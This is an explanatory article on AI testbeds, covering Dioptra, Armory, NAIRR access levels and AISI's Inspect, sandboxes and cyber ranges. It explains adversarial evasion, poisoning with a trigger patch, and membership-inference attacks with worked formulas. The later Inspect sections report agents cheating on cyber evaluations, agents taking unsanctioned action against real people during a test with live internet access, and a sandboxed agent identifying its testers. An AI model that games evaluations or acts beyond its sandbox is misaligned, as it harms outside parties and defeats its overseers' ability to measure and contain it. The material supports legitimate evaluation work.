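# Public and restricted testbeds for evaluating the robustness and safety of AI systems

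## What an AI testbed is and who may use one

An AI testbed is an environment set up for testing an AI system under controlled, repeatable conditions. It consists of software, data and computers, and sometimes physical equipment such as radios or grid controllers. Engineers used the word long before AI, for example for the rigs on which they ran aircraft engines before flight. The Science of Security Virtual Organization's *Testbeds for Security Experimentation* describes testbeds as realistic hardware and software settings for trying out components without the complete system around them. In AI, the component is usually a trained model, and the complete system is the car, hospital or office network in which the model will work.

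President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which the U.S. Code's *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative* chapter reprints, defined a testbed as a facility or mechanism for "rigorous, transparent, and replicable testing" of tools and technologies. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US measurement agency, describes its own facilities in nearly the same words on its *Research Testbeds* page. A bill text from the Senate Commerce Committee has almost the same definition and adds trustworthiness to the qualities a testbed should help evaluate.

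A definition that requires an AI testbed to be transparent would exclude a good deal of government testing. A laboratory that tests a model on secret data can be rigorous, and its own staff can repeat a result, but nobody outside can check either. It is therefore better to treat openness as something that varies between testbeds.

NIST's authority to build AI testbeds comes from a statute, not the revoked order. In August 2022, Congress added a passage to the U.S. Code that allows, but does not require, NIST's director to set up testbeds, including virtual ones, to study the weaknesses and conditions that lead AI systems to fail, malfunction or come under attack.

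### Benchmarks, testbeds and live trials

An AI testbed is a setup for running tests on AI systems. It often includes a benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Two teams that run the same benchmark on the same model in the same way should get about the same score. Testbed users can also change the conditions, add an attacker, or give the model tools and observe how it uses them.

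Engineers could use a benchmark, a testbed or a live trial to evaluate software that reads road signs from a car's camera. A benchmark might be ten thousand photographs of signs, each with its correct label. A testbed would let the engineers add rain, glare or stickers to the same signs and run the software again, one change at a time. In a live trial, the car drives on a public road. This is valuable because it will turn up things that nobody thought to prepare for, but the engineers cannot repeat the same traffic with only the weather changed, and a mistake can hurt someone.

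The distinction between a benchmark and a testbed is less clear for agents, which are AI models that have tools and act over many steps towards a goal. Testing whether an agent can repair a program or break into a server requires a computer for it to work on, not just a list of questions, so a benchmark for agents usually includes a small testbed.

### The parts of a testbed

Testers first decide what system to test. It may be a bare model or a finished product with filters and tools around it, and a result for one does not carry over to the other. Testers then need tasks for the system to perform or attacks for it to withstand. An adversarial attack is a deliberate change to a model's inputs or training data, or a series of queries, meant to make the model fail or leak information. Red teaming means having people or programs act as attackers to look for failures.

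The data may be images, documents, network traffic or sensor readings. The testbed also includes some form of isolation. For software, this is commonly a sandbox, a computing environment that limits what the tested system can reach. For work on hacking, it may be a cyber range, a simulated computer network on which people practise or measure attacks and defences. A sign-reading model that only returns labels needs little isolation, while an agent that can run commands needs a lot.

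Scoring turns what happened in the test into a result. It can be as simple as comparing two labels, or it can require an expert to read a long answer. The last step is to record the model version, settings, data and outputs. Without this record, nobody can repeat the test to check the result.

How standard these parts should be is debatable. In *Creating an AI Testbed for Government*, Huang (2022) proposed a testbed at NIST for AI systems that federal agencies buy. He argued against a single set of metrics because the systems differ too much in use and effect. Agencies would submit a packet on each model, covering its purpose, its makers, its training data and the people it affects. An interdisciplinary team would then design a test for that model and issue a "report card" with the method, the reasons for it, the results, known failure modes and advice on monitoring. But if every model gets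 its own test, a buyer cannot rank two of them as easily as with a common benchmark.

### Measuring robustness and safety

Robustness is how well a system keeps working when its inputs are disturbed, unusual or chosen by an attacker. Huang calls the opposite of robust "brittle". In her medical example, which involves no attacker, software for detecting a collapsed lung was highly accurate at one clinical site but did worse at a second, where the patients were different.

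The road sign shows how to put a number on it. Suppose the software reads 980 of 1,000 clean signs correctly, and 610 of the same signs after testers have put stickers on them. Its accuracy is 98% on clean signs and 61% on altered ones, and the gap of 37 points is a measure of its brittleness against stickers. More generally, let $f$ be the model, $x_i$ one of $n$ test images, $y_i$ its correct label and $S$ the set of changes that an attacker may make, with "no change" among them. The worst-case accuracy is

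$$R(S) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \min_{\delta \in S}\ \mathbf{1}\big[f(\delta(x_i)) = y_i\big]$$

where the bracket counts 1 for a correct reading and 0 for a wrong one. An image adds to the total only if the model reads it correctly under every permitted change. Since testers can seldom try every change, what they report is accuracy under the attacks they did try, and that figure can only be equal to $R(S)$ or higher. A cleverer attack next year may lower the score of a model that has not changed at all. It follows that a robustness score means little without the list of attacks behind it.

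Safety testers check whether a system does harm or helps someone else do it. A common example is a chatbot that gives hazardous instructions, such as how to make a poisonous gas from cleaning products. Testers send it requests for such instructions and count the answers that would work. They also need to include harmless questions, such as which cleaning products never to mix, because otherwise a chatbot that refused everything would get a perfect score. Scoring is harder than with road signs because someone has to judge whether an answer is usable, and the people best able to judge already know the dangerous answer.

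Robustness and safety overlap. A chatbot that refuses a plain request but complies when the user recasts it as a scene from a novel has failed a robustness test, with consequences for safety. A refusal also does not show that the model lacks the knowledge to comply. To find out what the model can do, testers may ask the developer for a reduced-safeguard model, a version whose refusals and filters are weakened or removed. Such a model should generally not be available for public download, so it becomes important to decide who may use it.

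### Four levels of access

At the open level, anyone may download and use the testbed, though a licence may set conditions on copying or resale. At the registered level, users must sign up, accept terms, and provide little more than a name and a working address. Registration mostly helps the operator know whom to contact or block.

At the vetted level, the operator approves the organisation or the project. Applicants must explain who they are, what they want to test and why, what makes them competent to do it, and often how they will protect what they receive. At the cleared level, users need a security clearance, however good their project is. A clearance is a government's decision, after a background check, that a person may see classified information.

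Operators have several quite different things to protect:

- The developer's model is valuable property, and a thief who copied its weights (the numbers that training produces) could run it without any safeguards.
- The test data lose their worth if they leak into the training of later models, which then score well by having seen the answers.
- Hazardous knowledge, such as a working recipe for a weapon, may appear in the questions, the marking guide or the model's own replies.
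- Classified facts can enter a test through the threats it imitates or the military systems it copies.
- Outside systems need protection from the test itself, because an agent that gets out of its sandbox may reach computers whose owners never agreed to take part.

Different risks require different controls. A well-built sandbox can keep an agent off the internet, but it doesn't keep test questions secret, and requiring users to hold a clearance doesn't contain the agent. A testbed therefore seldom has a single level of access, and its openness has to be described part by part. For example, an operator can release the software to everyone, keep the questions private and publish the results.

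### The federal inventory of testbeds

The US Networking and Information Technology Research and Development (NITRD) Program, which coordinates computing research across federal agencies, publishes the *AI R&D Testbed Inventory*, a list of 40 federally funded testbeds relevant to AI research. According to NITRD, the purposes of a testbed are to create benchmarking standards, let researchers check whether results can be reproduced, and build research communities. The inventory has columns for each testbed's name, host, funding agency, field of application, description, web link, location and type, and users can filter it by host, agency, field, and whether the facility is virtual or physical. It has no column for who may use a testbed or on what terms, so researchers have to look this up for each testbed separately.

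The inventory no longer appears to be maintained. The last update listed on its page is March 14, 2024. NITRD still linked to it from the programme's list of resources in April 2025, but a later version of the list omits it, along with a directory of federal AI research programmes and a portal on high-end computing. The missing link does not prove that the database was deleted, and the testbeds do not depend on it, but the figure of 40 is best read as an old count.

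The US government has continued to fund new testbeds. The National Science Foundation (NSF) has funded a group of "AI-ready" test beds for wireless communication, transport, disaster planning and precision farming. In one, Rutgers University–New Brunswick is building on COSMOS, an existing city-scale wireless project, to see how AI can make networks faster and more reliable. This project tests AI's usefulness more than its resistance to attack, but the word "testbed" covers both kinds of testing.

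### Mixed access in the NAIRR pilot

The National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) offers several levels of access within one programme. It is a shared service through which researchers in the United States obtain computing time, data, models, software and the use of testbeds that other bodies own. NSF launched it as a pilot in January 2024. Government Executive (2026) reported that the pilot was due to expire in January 2026, but in September 2026 NSF announced a permanent operations centre and said that NAIRR had supported more than 800 research projects so far. The San Diego Supercomputer Center (2026), which will run the centre with a partner in Texas, reports that the award is $35 million over five years.

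Open datasets and open models are readily available through the pilot's website, according to NSF, but researchers must apply for computing time and for access to certain models through an API, which lets a program send queries to a model on someone else's servers. NSF also lists open-source tools promised by DARPA, the US military's research agency, including some for robustness against adversarial attacks. Researchers must also apply to use the Department of Energy's AI testbeds. The one at Argonne National Laboratory offers several unusual kinds of AI chip, so researchers there are often testing the hardware.

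*Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026) describes the application process as of January 2026. The project must have an AI component, and every user must work through an eligible organisation physically based in the United States. In a proposal of fewer than three pages, applicants state the goal, calculate the computing and storage needed, name every team member, including students, and declare any restrictions on the material, such as export-controlled code or personal health records. At least two reviewers read the proposal. A committee with a representative from every resource provider then matches approved projects to machines. Applicants hear within three months, and setting up access takes another one to three weeks. A smaller start-up request, for up to three months on one resource, gets an answer within two weeks.

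This is vetting in the sense used above, but it is done mostly because machines are scarce. Reviewers ask whether the team is ready, whether the method is feasible and whether it needs the machines. Companies provide much of the supply, which can become unavailable. Dahan and colleagues marked the cloud offers of NVIDIA, Amazon and Google as "on pause". Users must make their research products openly available, and the pilot's website names the lead researchers and describes what they received. Applicants who want only government-funded machines can ask for their applications to be hidden from the non-government partners.

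Most users do not have to be US citizens, but some access-restricted federal facilities require citizenship. The pilot also includes a secure enclave, a closed computing environment for statistical work on federal data. Dahan and colleagues mention citizenship but not security clearance among the conditions for access, so the scheme they describe does not reach the cleared level.

The design goes back to the NAIRR Task Force's *Strengthening and Democratizing the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Innovation Ecosystem* (2023), a plan that Congress requested from an expert group. It called for an open zone and a secure zone, each with its own uniform rules, and for safeguards in line with the "Five Safes", a framework for handling confidential data. An operator who follows the framework considers the project, the people, the setting, the data and the outputs. The four levels of access mainly grade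 the project and the people. The setting, data and outputs still matter after a user has been let in. Even a fully trusted researcher may have to leave the raw data inside the enclave and take out only results that staff have checked.

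## Dioptra, free software for attacking and scoring a model

Dioptra is NIST's free software for attacking a machine-learning model under controlled conditions and measuring how much worse it then performs. It is an open-access testbed that users run on their own computers.

### Origins and current version

NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) built Dioptra with contractors. *Securing AI Testbed (Dioptra) Documentation* (Booth, Glasbrenner and colleagues, 2021) described a modular design in which researchers could swap one dataset, model, attack or defence for another. According to SC Media's *NIST releases open source platform for AI safety testing*, open-source development started in 2022, and the software stayed in unfinished "alpha" form until NIST released version 1.0.0 on July 26, 2024. That version had a web interface, user logins and a record of where every element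 of an experiment came from.

The 2024 release also met a requirement of Executive Order 14110, but NIST kept working on Dioptra after the order's revocation. PyPI (2026), the public index from which Python programmers install software, lists version 1.1.0 with a date of February 19, 2026. (It dates version 1.0.0 to January 2026, but that is only when the developers uploaded the old release to the index.)

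NIST originally built Dioptra to measure attacks on image classifiers, which are models that sort pictures into categories. NIST's *Dioptra*, the description that accompanies version 1.1.0, now describes a broader aim of assessing whether an AI system is trustworthy, which includes safety, privacy, fairness and explainability as well as security. In practice, users have to add much of what this broader assessment needs themselves. When the NCCoE announced a talk on Dioptra, it said that the immediate focus had been on security and resilience, and that measures of other qualities would be easy to incorporate.

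The same applies to language models. NIST's *Dioptra 1.1.0 documentation* lists no chapter on them in its table of contents, and NIST explains the need for Dioptra with an example about "predictive AI", meaning models that classify or forecast. Dioptra runs whatever Python code a user gives it, so a programmer could write one function that sends prompts to a chatbot and another that scores the replies. But the programmer would have to supply the prompts and the scoring rule, and might also have to build a suitable computing environment. Inspect, the British government's open evaluation software, is a better choice for testers who want ready-made tools for language models and agents.

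### Evasion, poisoning and oracle attacks

NIST's *Motivation*, a page of the documentation, divides attacks on predictive models into three families: evasion, poisoning, and privacy or "oracle" attacks.

In an evasion attack, the attacker alters the model's input. The change may be noise that a person would hardly notice or a colourful patch that anyone can see. An attacker can print such a patch and fix it to a real object, so evasion does not require access to the computer running the model. The stickers on road signs in the earlier example were an evasion attack.

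In a poisoning attack, the attacker alters the training data so that the model learns a false association. For example, an attacker might add a few hundred photographs to the sign reader's training set, showing stop signs with a small yellow square in the corner, all labeled "speed limit". The finished model may read ordinary signs correctly and misread only those with a yellow square, so a test on clean images would miss the problem. To measure the damage, testers train the model once on clean data and once on poisoned data, then compare the two. A poisoning experiment therefore takes much more computation than an evasion experiment on a finished model.

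In an oracle attack, the attacker tries to learn something about the model or its training data, typically by sending queries and studying the answers. Some attackers try to copy the model, while others try to find out whether a particular record, such as a patient's scan, was in the training data. The second kind of attack relies on the fact that many models are more confident about examples they have trained on. The model's accuracy doesn't measure how well these attacks work, because they can succeed even when all its answers are correct. Testers can give the attacker 1,000 scans, half of them from the training set, and ask which ones the model was trained on. Random guessing would get about 500 right, so a score of 620 would indicate that the model is leaking information about the patients in its training data.

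NIST describes an equally wide range of defences. Some change how developers train the model, while others clean up the input before the model receives it. Researchers then look for attacks that defeat the new defences, and NIST says this competition makes it extremely difficult to evaluate defences in a principled way. A defence that stops one attack may fail against another, or on a different model or dataset. Dioptra is meant to make it practical to test many combinations of attack, defence, model and dataset.

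### How a gradient attack works

The fast gradient sign method is one of the oldest and simplest evasion attacks. It comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* by Ian Goodfellow and colleagues, according to TensorFlow's *Adversarial example using FGSM*, a tutorial for programmers. The attacker computes an altered image $x'$ from the original image $x$:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

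Here $x$ is a list of pixel values, each between 0 (dark) and 1 (bright), $y$ is the correct label, and $\theta$ stands for the model's weights. $L$ is the loss, a number that grows as the model gives less probability to the correct label. The gradient $\nabla_x L$ has one entry per pixel value, which is the rate at which the loss would change if that value went up slightly. The sign function replaces each entry with +1 if brightening would raise the loss, −1 if it would lower it, and 0 if it would make no difference. The step size $\varepsilon$ (epsilon) is the most that any pixel value may change.

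Suppose three pixels have values of 0.50, 0.20 and 0.80, with gradients of +0.3, −0.1 and +0.02. With $\varepsilon = 0.03$, the attacker changes the values to 0.53, 0.17 and 0.83. The third value moves as far as the first, although its gradient is much smaller. If a value would fall below 0 or rise above 1, the attacker sets it to that limit to keep the image valid.

To see why the attacker uses only the signs, let $\delta_i$ be the change to pixel value $i$. For small changes,

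$$L(x+\delta) \approx L(x) + \sum_i \delta_i \,\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i}$$

If every $\delta_i$ must lie between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$, the sum is greatest when each $\delta_i$ has size $\varepsilon$ and the same sign as its gradient. The attack is therefore the best possible under this approximation.

The approximation also explains how a tiny change to an image can greatly affect a model's output. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. Suppose the gradients have an average size of only 0.001 and the attacker chooses $\varepsilon = 2/255$, which is two steps on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255. The change to each value adds almost nothing to the loss, but together the changes raise it by about $150{,}528 \times 0.001 \times 2/255 \approx 1.18$. The standard loss for classifiers is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct label,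 so an increase of that size would cut the probability from 90% to about 28%.

Real models are not linear, so a single large step can overshoot. A textbook on eCampusOntario, a platform for open teaching materials, explains that the one-step attack is fast but that its success rate is sometimes low. Kurakin and colleagues therefore proposed taking several small steps in 2016, and Madry and colleagues developed the idea further into projected gradient descent (PGD). The attacker recalculates the gradient after each step:

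$$x_{t+1} = \operatorname{clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\Big(x_t + \alpha \cdot \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x_t, y)\big)\Big)$$

where $x_t$ is the image after $t$ steps and $\alpha$ is the size of one step. The clip operation pulls back any pixel value that has moved further than $\varepsilon$ from where it started. The attacker has the same total allowance as before but uses it better, at the price of more computing time.

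### A worked example with a defence

Suppose testers run the one-step attack on the sign reader at two strengths, using 1,000 images. They then repeat the test with a defence that compresses every image as a JPEG before it reaches the model. JPEG compression discards fine detail, which can remove some of the attacker's changes. HEART's *DoD Tutorial*, a guide to another open testing library, includes this defence for a model that detects objects from a drone. The figures below are invented for illustration.

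| Share of signs read correctly | Clean images | Attack at ε = 2/255 | Attack at ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 98% | 72% | 31% |
| JPEG compression | 95% | 86% | 52% |

Compression raises accuracy by 14 points under the weaker attack and by 21 points under the stronger one. But it lowers accuracy on clean images by 3 points because it removes some detail that the model needed.

Whether the defence is worth having depends on how often attacks happen. Let $p$ be the share of signs that an attacker has altered at the weaker strength. Compression lowers accuracy by 3 points on unaltered signs and raises it by 14 on altered ones, so it reduces the total number of errors only if $0.14p > 0.03(1-p)$, or $p$ is above about 18%. Very few roads have that many altered signs. But an error caused by an attacker may be much more dangerous than an ordinary one, since the attacker can choose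 which sign to alter. If the buyer counts it as ten times as bad, the threshold falls to about 2%. The test measures only accuracy, so the buyer has to estimate how often attacks will happen and how much harm they would do.

### Running the experiment in Dioptra

According to Nextgov's *NIST promotes testbed to address threats targeting ML systems* (2022), NIST recommends that before using Dioptra, researchers write down their assumptions about the threat and about how they will deploy the model. They should then decide which attacks are relevant and which metrics fit the most serious risks. NIST also asks them to consider whether the product needs machine learning at all.

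To install Dioptra, the user downloads several containers, which are packages that each hold a program and everything it needs to run. Once the containers are running, the user can open Dioptra in a web browser as a site on their own machine. The user also gives Dioptra access to the folder with the road-sign images.

The user next writes the experiment as a set of Python functions, or finds existing ones. The example adversarial experiment in NIST's *Workflow Architecture* has separate functions for preparing a dataset, training a model, generating adversarial images and evaluating the model. The user registers these functions as "tasks" inside a plugin, Dioptra's name for a collection of Python files, and specifies each task's input and output types.

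An "entrypoint" chains tasks into a workflow. NIST's example has one entrypoint that prepares the data, trains the model and saves it, and another that loads a dataset, computes the attack and saves the altered images. For the sign reader, the user would add a third. It would load the saved model and the altered images, compress the images if the defence is on, and record the accuracy.

NIST's *Entrypoints* explains how to connect and configure Dioptra's workflows. A job can take a saved file from an earlier job, such as a trained model, as input. Workflows can let the user set values such as $\varepsilon$ for each run. Dioptra checks that the types match before anything runs, so a user who passes text to a task that needs a table of data gets a warning.

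These types also make attacks and defences interchangeable. To replace the one-step attack with the multi-step attack, the user attaches a different task that takes the same inputs and returns images in the same form. The rest of the workflow stays the same, so a difference in the score should come from the attack.

The user then places the entrypoint in an experiment, enters $\varepsilon = 2/255$ and submits the job. According to NIST's *Architecture Overview*, Dioptra puts the job in a queue. A worker, which is a container with the necessary machine-learning libraries, takes the job and runs its tasks in order. It records statistics and metrics along the way and saves any files the tasks produce. Dioptra comes with two standard workers, one each for the machine-learning libraries TensorFlow and PyTorch, and users can build others.

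When the job finishes, the user can read the accuracy on its page. Dioptra also keeps snapshots, which NIST's *Dioptra Components* defines as specific versions of the experiment, plugin, entrypoint and saved files. If someone later edits the attack code, the old result remains linked to the old code. A colleague can rerun the job with the same settings and check whether the score is the same. A colleague at another organisation would also need the model and the images, which the owner may not want to share.

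The table in the worked example needs only six scores, so a user could submit the jobs by hand. But a larger study that tests five attacks at four strengths against six defences, on three models and two datasets, has 720 combinations. For a study that size, users can control Dioptra from a Python program instead of the web interface. NIST's *Create Entrypoints* has sample code for this, and a short loop could submit all 720 jobs.

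### Scarce published results

Measured results from Dioptra are hard to find. NIST's basic tutorial, *Running Hello World*, takes the user through the whole process, from code to plugin to queue, and its output is a one-line greeting in a log. The OECD's *Dioptra*, an entry in an international catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI, lets users submit their experience but lists no use cases.

The evidence that the attacks themselves work is much stronger. In a public PyTorch tutorial, programmers use the fast gradient sign method to fool a model that reads handwritten digits. In the HEART tutorial, the drone model is vulnerable to PGD. Neither tutorial uses Dioptra, so they support the choice of attacks but don't show that Dioptra has improved anyone's model.

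Companies may be using Dioptra despite the lack of published results. A company that tests its own product in private has little reason to publish the score, especially a bad one, and does not have to report to NIST. Without published results, the main argument for Dioptra is its design, and outsiders cannot look up scores to compare two commercial models.

### Why Dioptra can be open

Dioptra contains little that needs protection. Researchers have already published attacks such as the fast gradient sign method, and free tutorials teach them, so withholding the software would hardly slow an attacker. Experiments can use public datasets. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Dioptra Test Platform*, the official catalogue record, lists the access level as "public" and links to the source code. NIST licenses the parts it holds copyright in under Creative Commons terms that let anyone copy and adapt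 them with credit.

Owners can use Dioptra to test a model without sharing it, which matters because the model is usually the most valuable item in the test. A hospital could install Dioptra on a computer inside its own network, attack its diagnostic model with real scans and keep the results. NIST would not see the model or the patients' data, or know that the test had taken place. JD Supra's *AI Testing*, a legal commentary on Dioptra, recommends that users consider local deployment because it avoids sharing the model with a third party.

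The same commentary warns companies that rent an AI service to check first whether their contract allows such testing and to make sure the test does not disrupt the service. The gradient attack also requires the model's weights, which a customer who can only send queries does not have. The customer could estimate the gradient by nudging one pixel value at a time up and then down and comparing the replies, but for an image with 150,528 values this takes more than 300,000 queries per step. More efficient methods exist, including attacks prepared on a similar model and then tried on the rented one, but a model's owner can still test it much more thoroughly than a renter can.

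Dioptra is openly available, but that does not help an organisation that wants different levels of access within its own installation. NIST's intended uses include red teaming "in a controlled environment" and public challenges, and the organiser of either would want to let participants see some things and not others. Dioptra has user logins but only one group, called "public", according to the documentation for version 1.1.0. Finer access controls were "coming soon" in the official record of July 2024 and still "coming soon" in the description of the February 2026 release. An organiser who needs strict separation would have to run several installations or control access by other means. Laboratories can build such controls around their own platforms, as with Mjölnir, the US Energy Department's AI testbed, where staff apply similar attacks.

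### Limits of self-run tests

Dioptra is free, but it takes skill and computing power to use. SC Media reported that it comes with demonstrations for people with little programming experience, and these may be enough to repeat an existing experiment. A new experiment requires someone who can write Python, define a workflow in a configuration file and understand the attack. Even in the greeting tutorial, a job stays in the queue indefinitely if the queue's name does not exactly match the name in the worker's configuration file. Dioptra can run on a laptop, but NIST warns that computing power is very limited there. SC Media said the official testing used an NVIDIA server with four graphics processors.

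Another problem is that nobody checks the results. A developer can try ten attacks and report only the three that the model withstood, or choose an $\varepsilon$ so small that almost any model would pass. Dioptra's records show these choices, but the developer decides whether to share them. NIST also intends Dioptra for buyers and auditors, who can repeat the test if the developer gives them the model. Otherwise they should at least ask for the list of attacks, the values of $\varepsilon$, the accuracy on clean images and the exact version of the model. They learn very little from a statement that a company "tested the model with Dioptra", because Dioptra has no pass mark and will run weak tests as well as strong ones.

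A good score can also mislead an honest tester. In the worked example, JPEG compression raised accuracy under the weaker attack from 72% to 86%, but the attacker did not know about the compression. Suppose a better-informed attacker uses the multi-step method and accounts for the compression when calculating each step. Accuracy might then fall to 57% with the defence and 55% without it (these figures are also invented). The benefit would shrink from 14 points to 2, and the defence would still lower accuracy on clean images by 3 points. Testers should therefore design attacks specifically against the defence they are evaluating, though a defence that scores well against those attacks may still fail against new ones.

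### Armory, a similar tool from DARPA

Armory is another open program for testing models against adversarial attacks. It came out of DARPA's Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD) programme. Armory also runs its experiments in containers, so different teams can work in the same software environment.

Dioptra and Armory overlap a great deal but suit somewhat different jobs. GARD paid research teams to invent defences, and DARPA needed a way to compare them. Armory therefore centres on prepared scenarios, each with a set task, dataset and type of attack, in which teams can test their defences. This makes it easier to compare two defences fairly. Dioptra is more general and lets users define and track their own experiments.

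Dioptra is the safer choice for a new project because NIST released a version in 2026. DARPA funds its programmes for a limited time, and it is unclear whether anyone still maintains Armory. Machine-learning libraries change quickly, so a testing program that nobody updates may stop working with current models within a few years.

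## Inspect, open British software with private tests

Unlike Dioptra, Inspect comes with ready-made prompts and scoring rules for testing language models and agents. The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (UK AISI, or AISI) developed Inspect and released it as open source in May 2024. Anyone can install it with one command. AISI is a government body that tests frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. It runs many of its own tests with Inspect, but it has not publicly released its hardest tests, in which agents attack simulated company networks.

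### From a question to a logged score

An Inspect evaluation is a "task" with three parts, according to *Inspect*, AISI's introductory guide to the software. The dataset is a table of inputs, each with a target answer or guidance for marking. The solver, which can be either an agent or a single call to the model, attempts each input. The scorer marks the solver's final output.

AISI's introductory example borrows from the Sally-Anne test, which psychologists use to find out whether a person understands that someone else can hold a false belief. In one input, Hannah and Noah are on a patio with a sweater in a bucket. Noah leaves, and Hannah moves the sweater to the pantry. The model has to say where Hannah will look for it. The target is "pantry", since she moved it herself. (For Noah, the right answer would be the bucket.)

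The solver in this example adds an instruction to reason step by step, sends the prompt to the model and collects the reply, then has the model criticise and improve its reply. Suppose the final reply is "Hannah moved the sweater, so she will look in the pantry." A scorer that accepted only the word "pantry" would mark this wrong, so the example uses a language model as the grader, which compares the reply with the target and marks it correct. Inspect combines the marks for all the questions into a score and saves a log, which the tester can read question by question in a viewer.

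Testers can switch models by changing one name in the command. Inspect can connect to the main commercial providers or load an open model on the tester's own computer. A fair comparison between models requires using the same solver. If one developer reports a score with the self-criticism step and another reports one without it, the difference may come from that step. Grading models make mistakes, so testers should check a sample of their marks by hand.

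Logs matter even more for agents, because an agent can reach the right result in the wrong way. In July 2026, AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. Testers can only catch this by examining what the agent did, but a single run may produce more text than anyone wants to read. AISI has released two open tools, Inspect Scout and Transect, to help testers examine the logs.

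Other testers also use Inspect. AISI reports that more than 240 people have contributed code, and a companion collection offers over 200 ready-made evaluations. METR, a research non-profit that measures the length of tasks AI models can complete, built its own testing platform on top of Inspect. Apollo Research, which also tests frontier models, gave up its internal framework for Inspect after a three-month trial. These examples come from AISI's own announcement, but Apollo's decision is good evidence that Inspect is useful, since Apollo already had a working framework.

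### Three kinds of isolation

AISI released the Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit in August 2025 to make it safer to run the commands that AI agents write. AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* explains that Inspect and the model both stay outside the sandbox. When the model asks to run a command, Inspect sends it into the sandbox and returns the output to the model, which then chooses its next step. The sandbox therefore needs no connection to the company that hosts the model. AISI acknowledges that an agent might in future try to attack Inspect's code from inside the sandbox, and says that it is working on defences.

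AISI classifies isolation along three axes. Tooling isolation limits which tools the model can call, including whether it can run code. Host isolation protects the machine that runs the commands. Network isolation limits the agent's access to other systems and the internet.

The right settings depend on the test. The table compares the questions about Hannah's sweater with an invented cyber test, in which an agent has to break into a practice server and find a hidden file.

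| Kind of isolation | Questions about the sweater | Attack on a practice server |
|---|---|---|
| Tooling | No tools, only written replies | A command line and security software |
| Host | An ordinary computer is enough | A separate virtual machine |
| Network | No access to other systems | Access to the practice server only |

In the question test, the model can only write text, and nobody runs that text as a command, so host and network isolation hardly matter. The same tooling restrictions would make the cyber test useless, because an agent without a command line would score zero however skilled it was. The tester therefore has to loosen those restrictions and rely on host and network isolation to prevent damage.

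The toolkit has three plugins with different strengths of isolation. Docker Compose runs several containers together and is the easiest to start with. The Kubernetes plugin handles larger environments and starts or stops containers as needed. The Proxmox plugin uses virtual machines, which AISI recommends for high-risk tests. Containers share the core of the host's operating system, so a flaw in that core may let an agent escape. A virtual machine has its own operating system, which adds another barrier.

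A strong virtual machine does not protect outsiders if it has an open connection to the internet. AISI's *Incident Report* disclosed that in July 2026, agents in one of AISI's own cyber tests with live internet access took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

Inspect can also hold back individual commands. AISI's documentation page *Extensions* describes "approvers", which decide whether a tool call goes ahead. A person can approve every call or only certain kinds, or a program can approve, reject or escalate them. Human approval suits a short test but would be very slow in a run of many hours. AISI leaves these choices to the user. One of Inspect's two built-in settings runs the agent's commands in the same file system as the evaluation, and AISI warns that it is only for people who already work inside another sandbox.

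None of the three axes covers what an agent can learn about its surroundings. In April 2026, AISI reported that it had run OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sandbox on its research platform. Despite countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred the identity of one human operator and reconstructed a timeline of some of AISI's research. Such knowledge could affect a test's result even if the agent never escapes the sandbox, because a model may behave differently when it can tell who is testing it.

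AISI has helped several others adopt the toolkit's sandboxes, including METR, Apollo Research and CAISI, the AI testing centre inside NIST.

### The Engineering Playbook

Inspect and a sandbox are enough for a small team, but a large laboratory also has to manage computers, accounts and costs. In June 2026, AISI published its Engineering Playbook, a guide to this wider infrastructure in five layers:

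- "Evaluate" covers the testing framework itself.
- "Isolate" explains how to run untrusted code, with containment that fits the risk.
- "Connect" sits between researchers and the companies whose models they call, so that the organisation can audit the calls and control the cost.
- "Run" covers the researcher's working platform, including the machine, data and computing power.
- "Scale" deals with hosting the largest open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download) on supercomputers.

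AISI's cyber tests show why the Connect layer is needed. AISI allows up to 100 million tokens, the word fragments that models process, for each attempt at a simulated network, so ten attempts can use a billion. If every researcher had a separate account with each model company, the laboratory would struggle to tell who had spent what, or who had sent a hazardous request.

AISI says it has opened "parts" of its research stack, shares its methods and infrastructure where it can, and links to code in the Playbook "where it exists". Its announcement does not list what it left out or explain why. An outside team can follow the design but cannot tell how closely its version would match AISI's platform.

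AISI suggests that organisations could use the Playbook to build "their own AISI", but they would still need money and the cooperation of model developers. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) put AISI's government funding at £360 million, while CAISI was due to receive about $10 million for the year. AISI was the only government organisation outside the United States with access for safety testing to Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the US company Anthropic.

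### "The Last Ones"

AISI tested Mythos Preview on a private cyber range called "The Last Ones". AISI had long tested models on capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model exploits a weakness in a system to find hidden text. These challenges test one skill at a time, whereas an attack on a real company takes many steps across many machines. The Last Ones simulates a corporate network and has 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to full control. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete them.

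The agent's goal is to take sensitive data from a protected internal database. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the steps fall into nine milestones, which measure progress in unfinished runs. Without this partial credit, every model before Mythos Preview would have scored zero, and AISI could not have distinguished a model that nearly finished from one that failed at the start.

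In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range, in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview could not finish a second range, "Cooling Tower", which focuses on the systems that control industrial equipment. AISI cautioned that this did not show the model was bad at attacking such equipment, because the model got stuck in the part of the range made up of ordinary office computers.

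A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported results for a newer saved version (checkpoint) of Mythos Preview. This version finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10.

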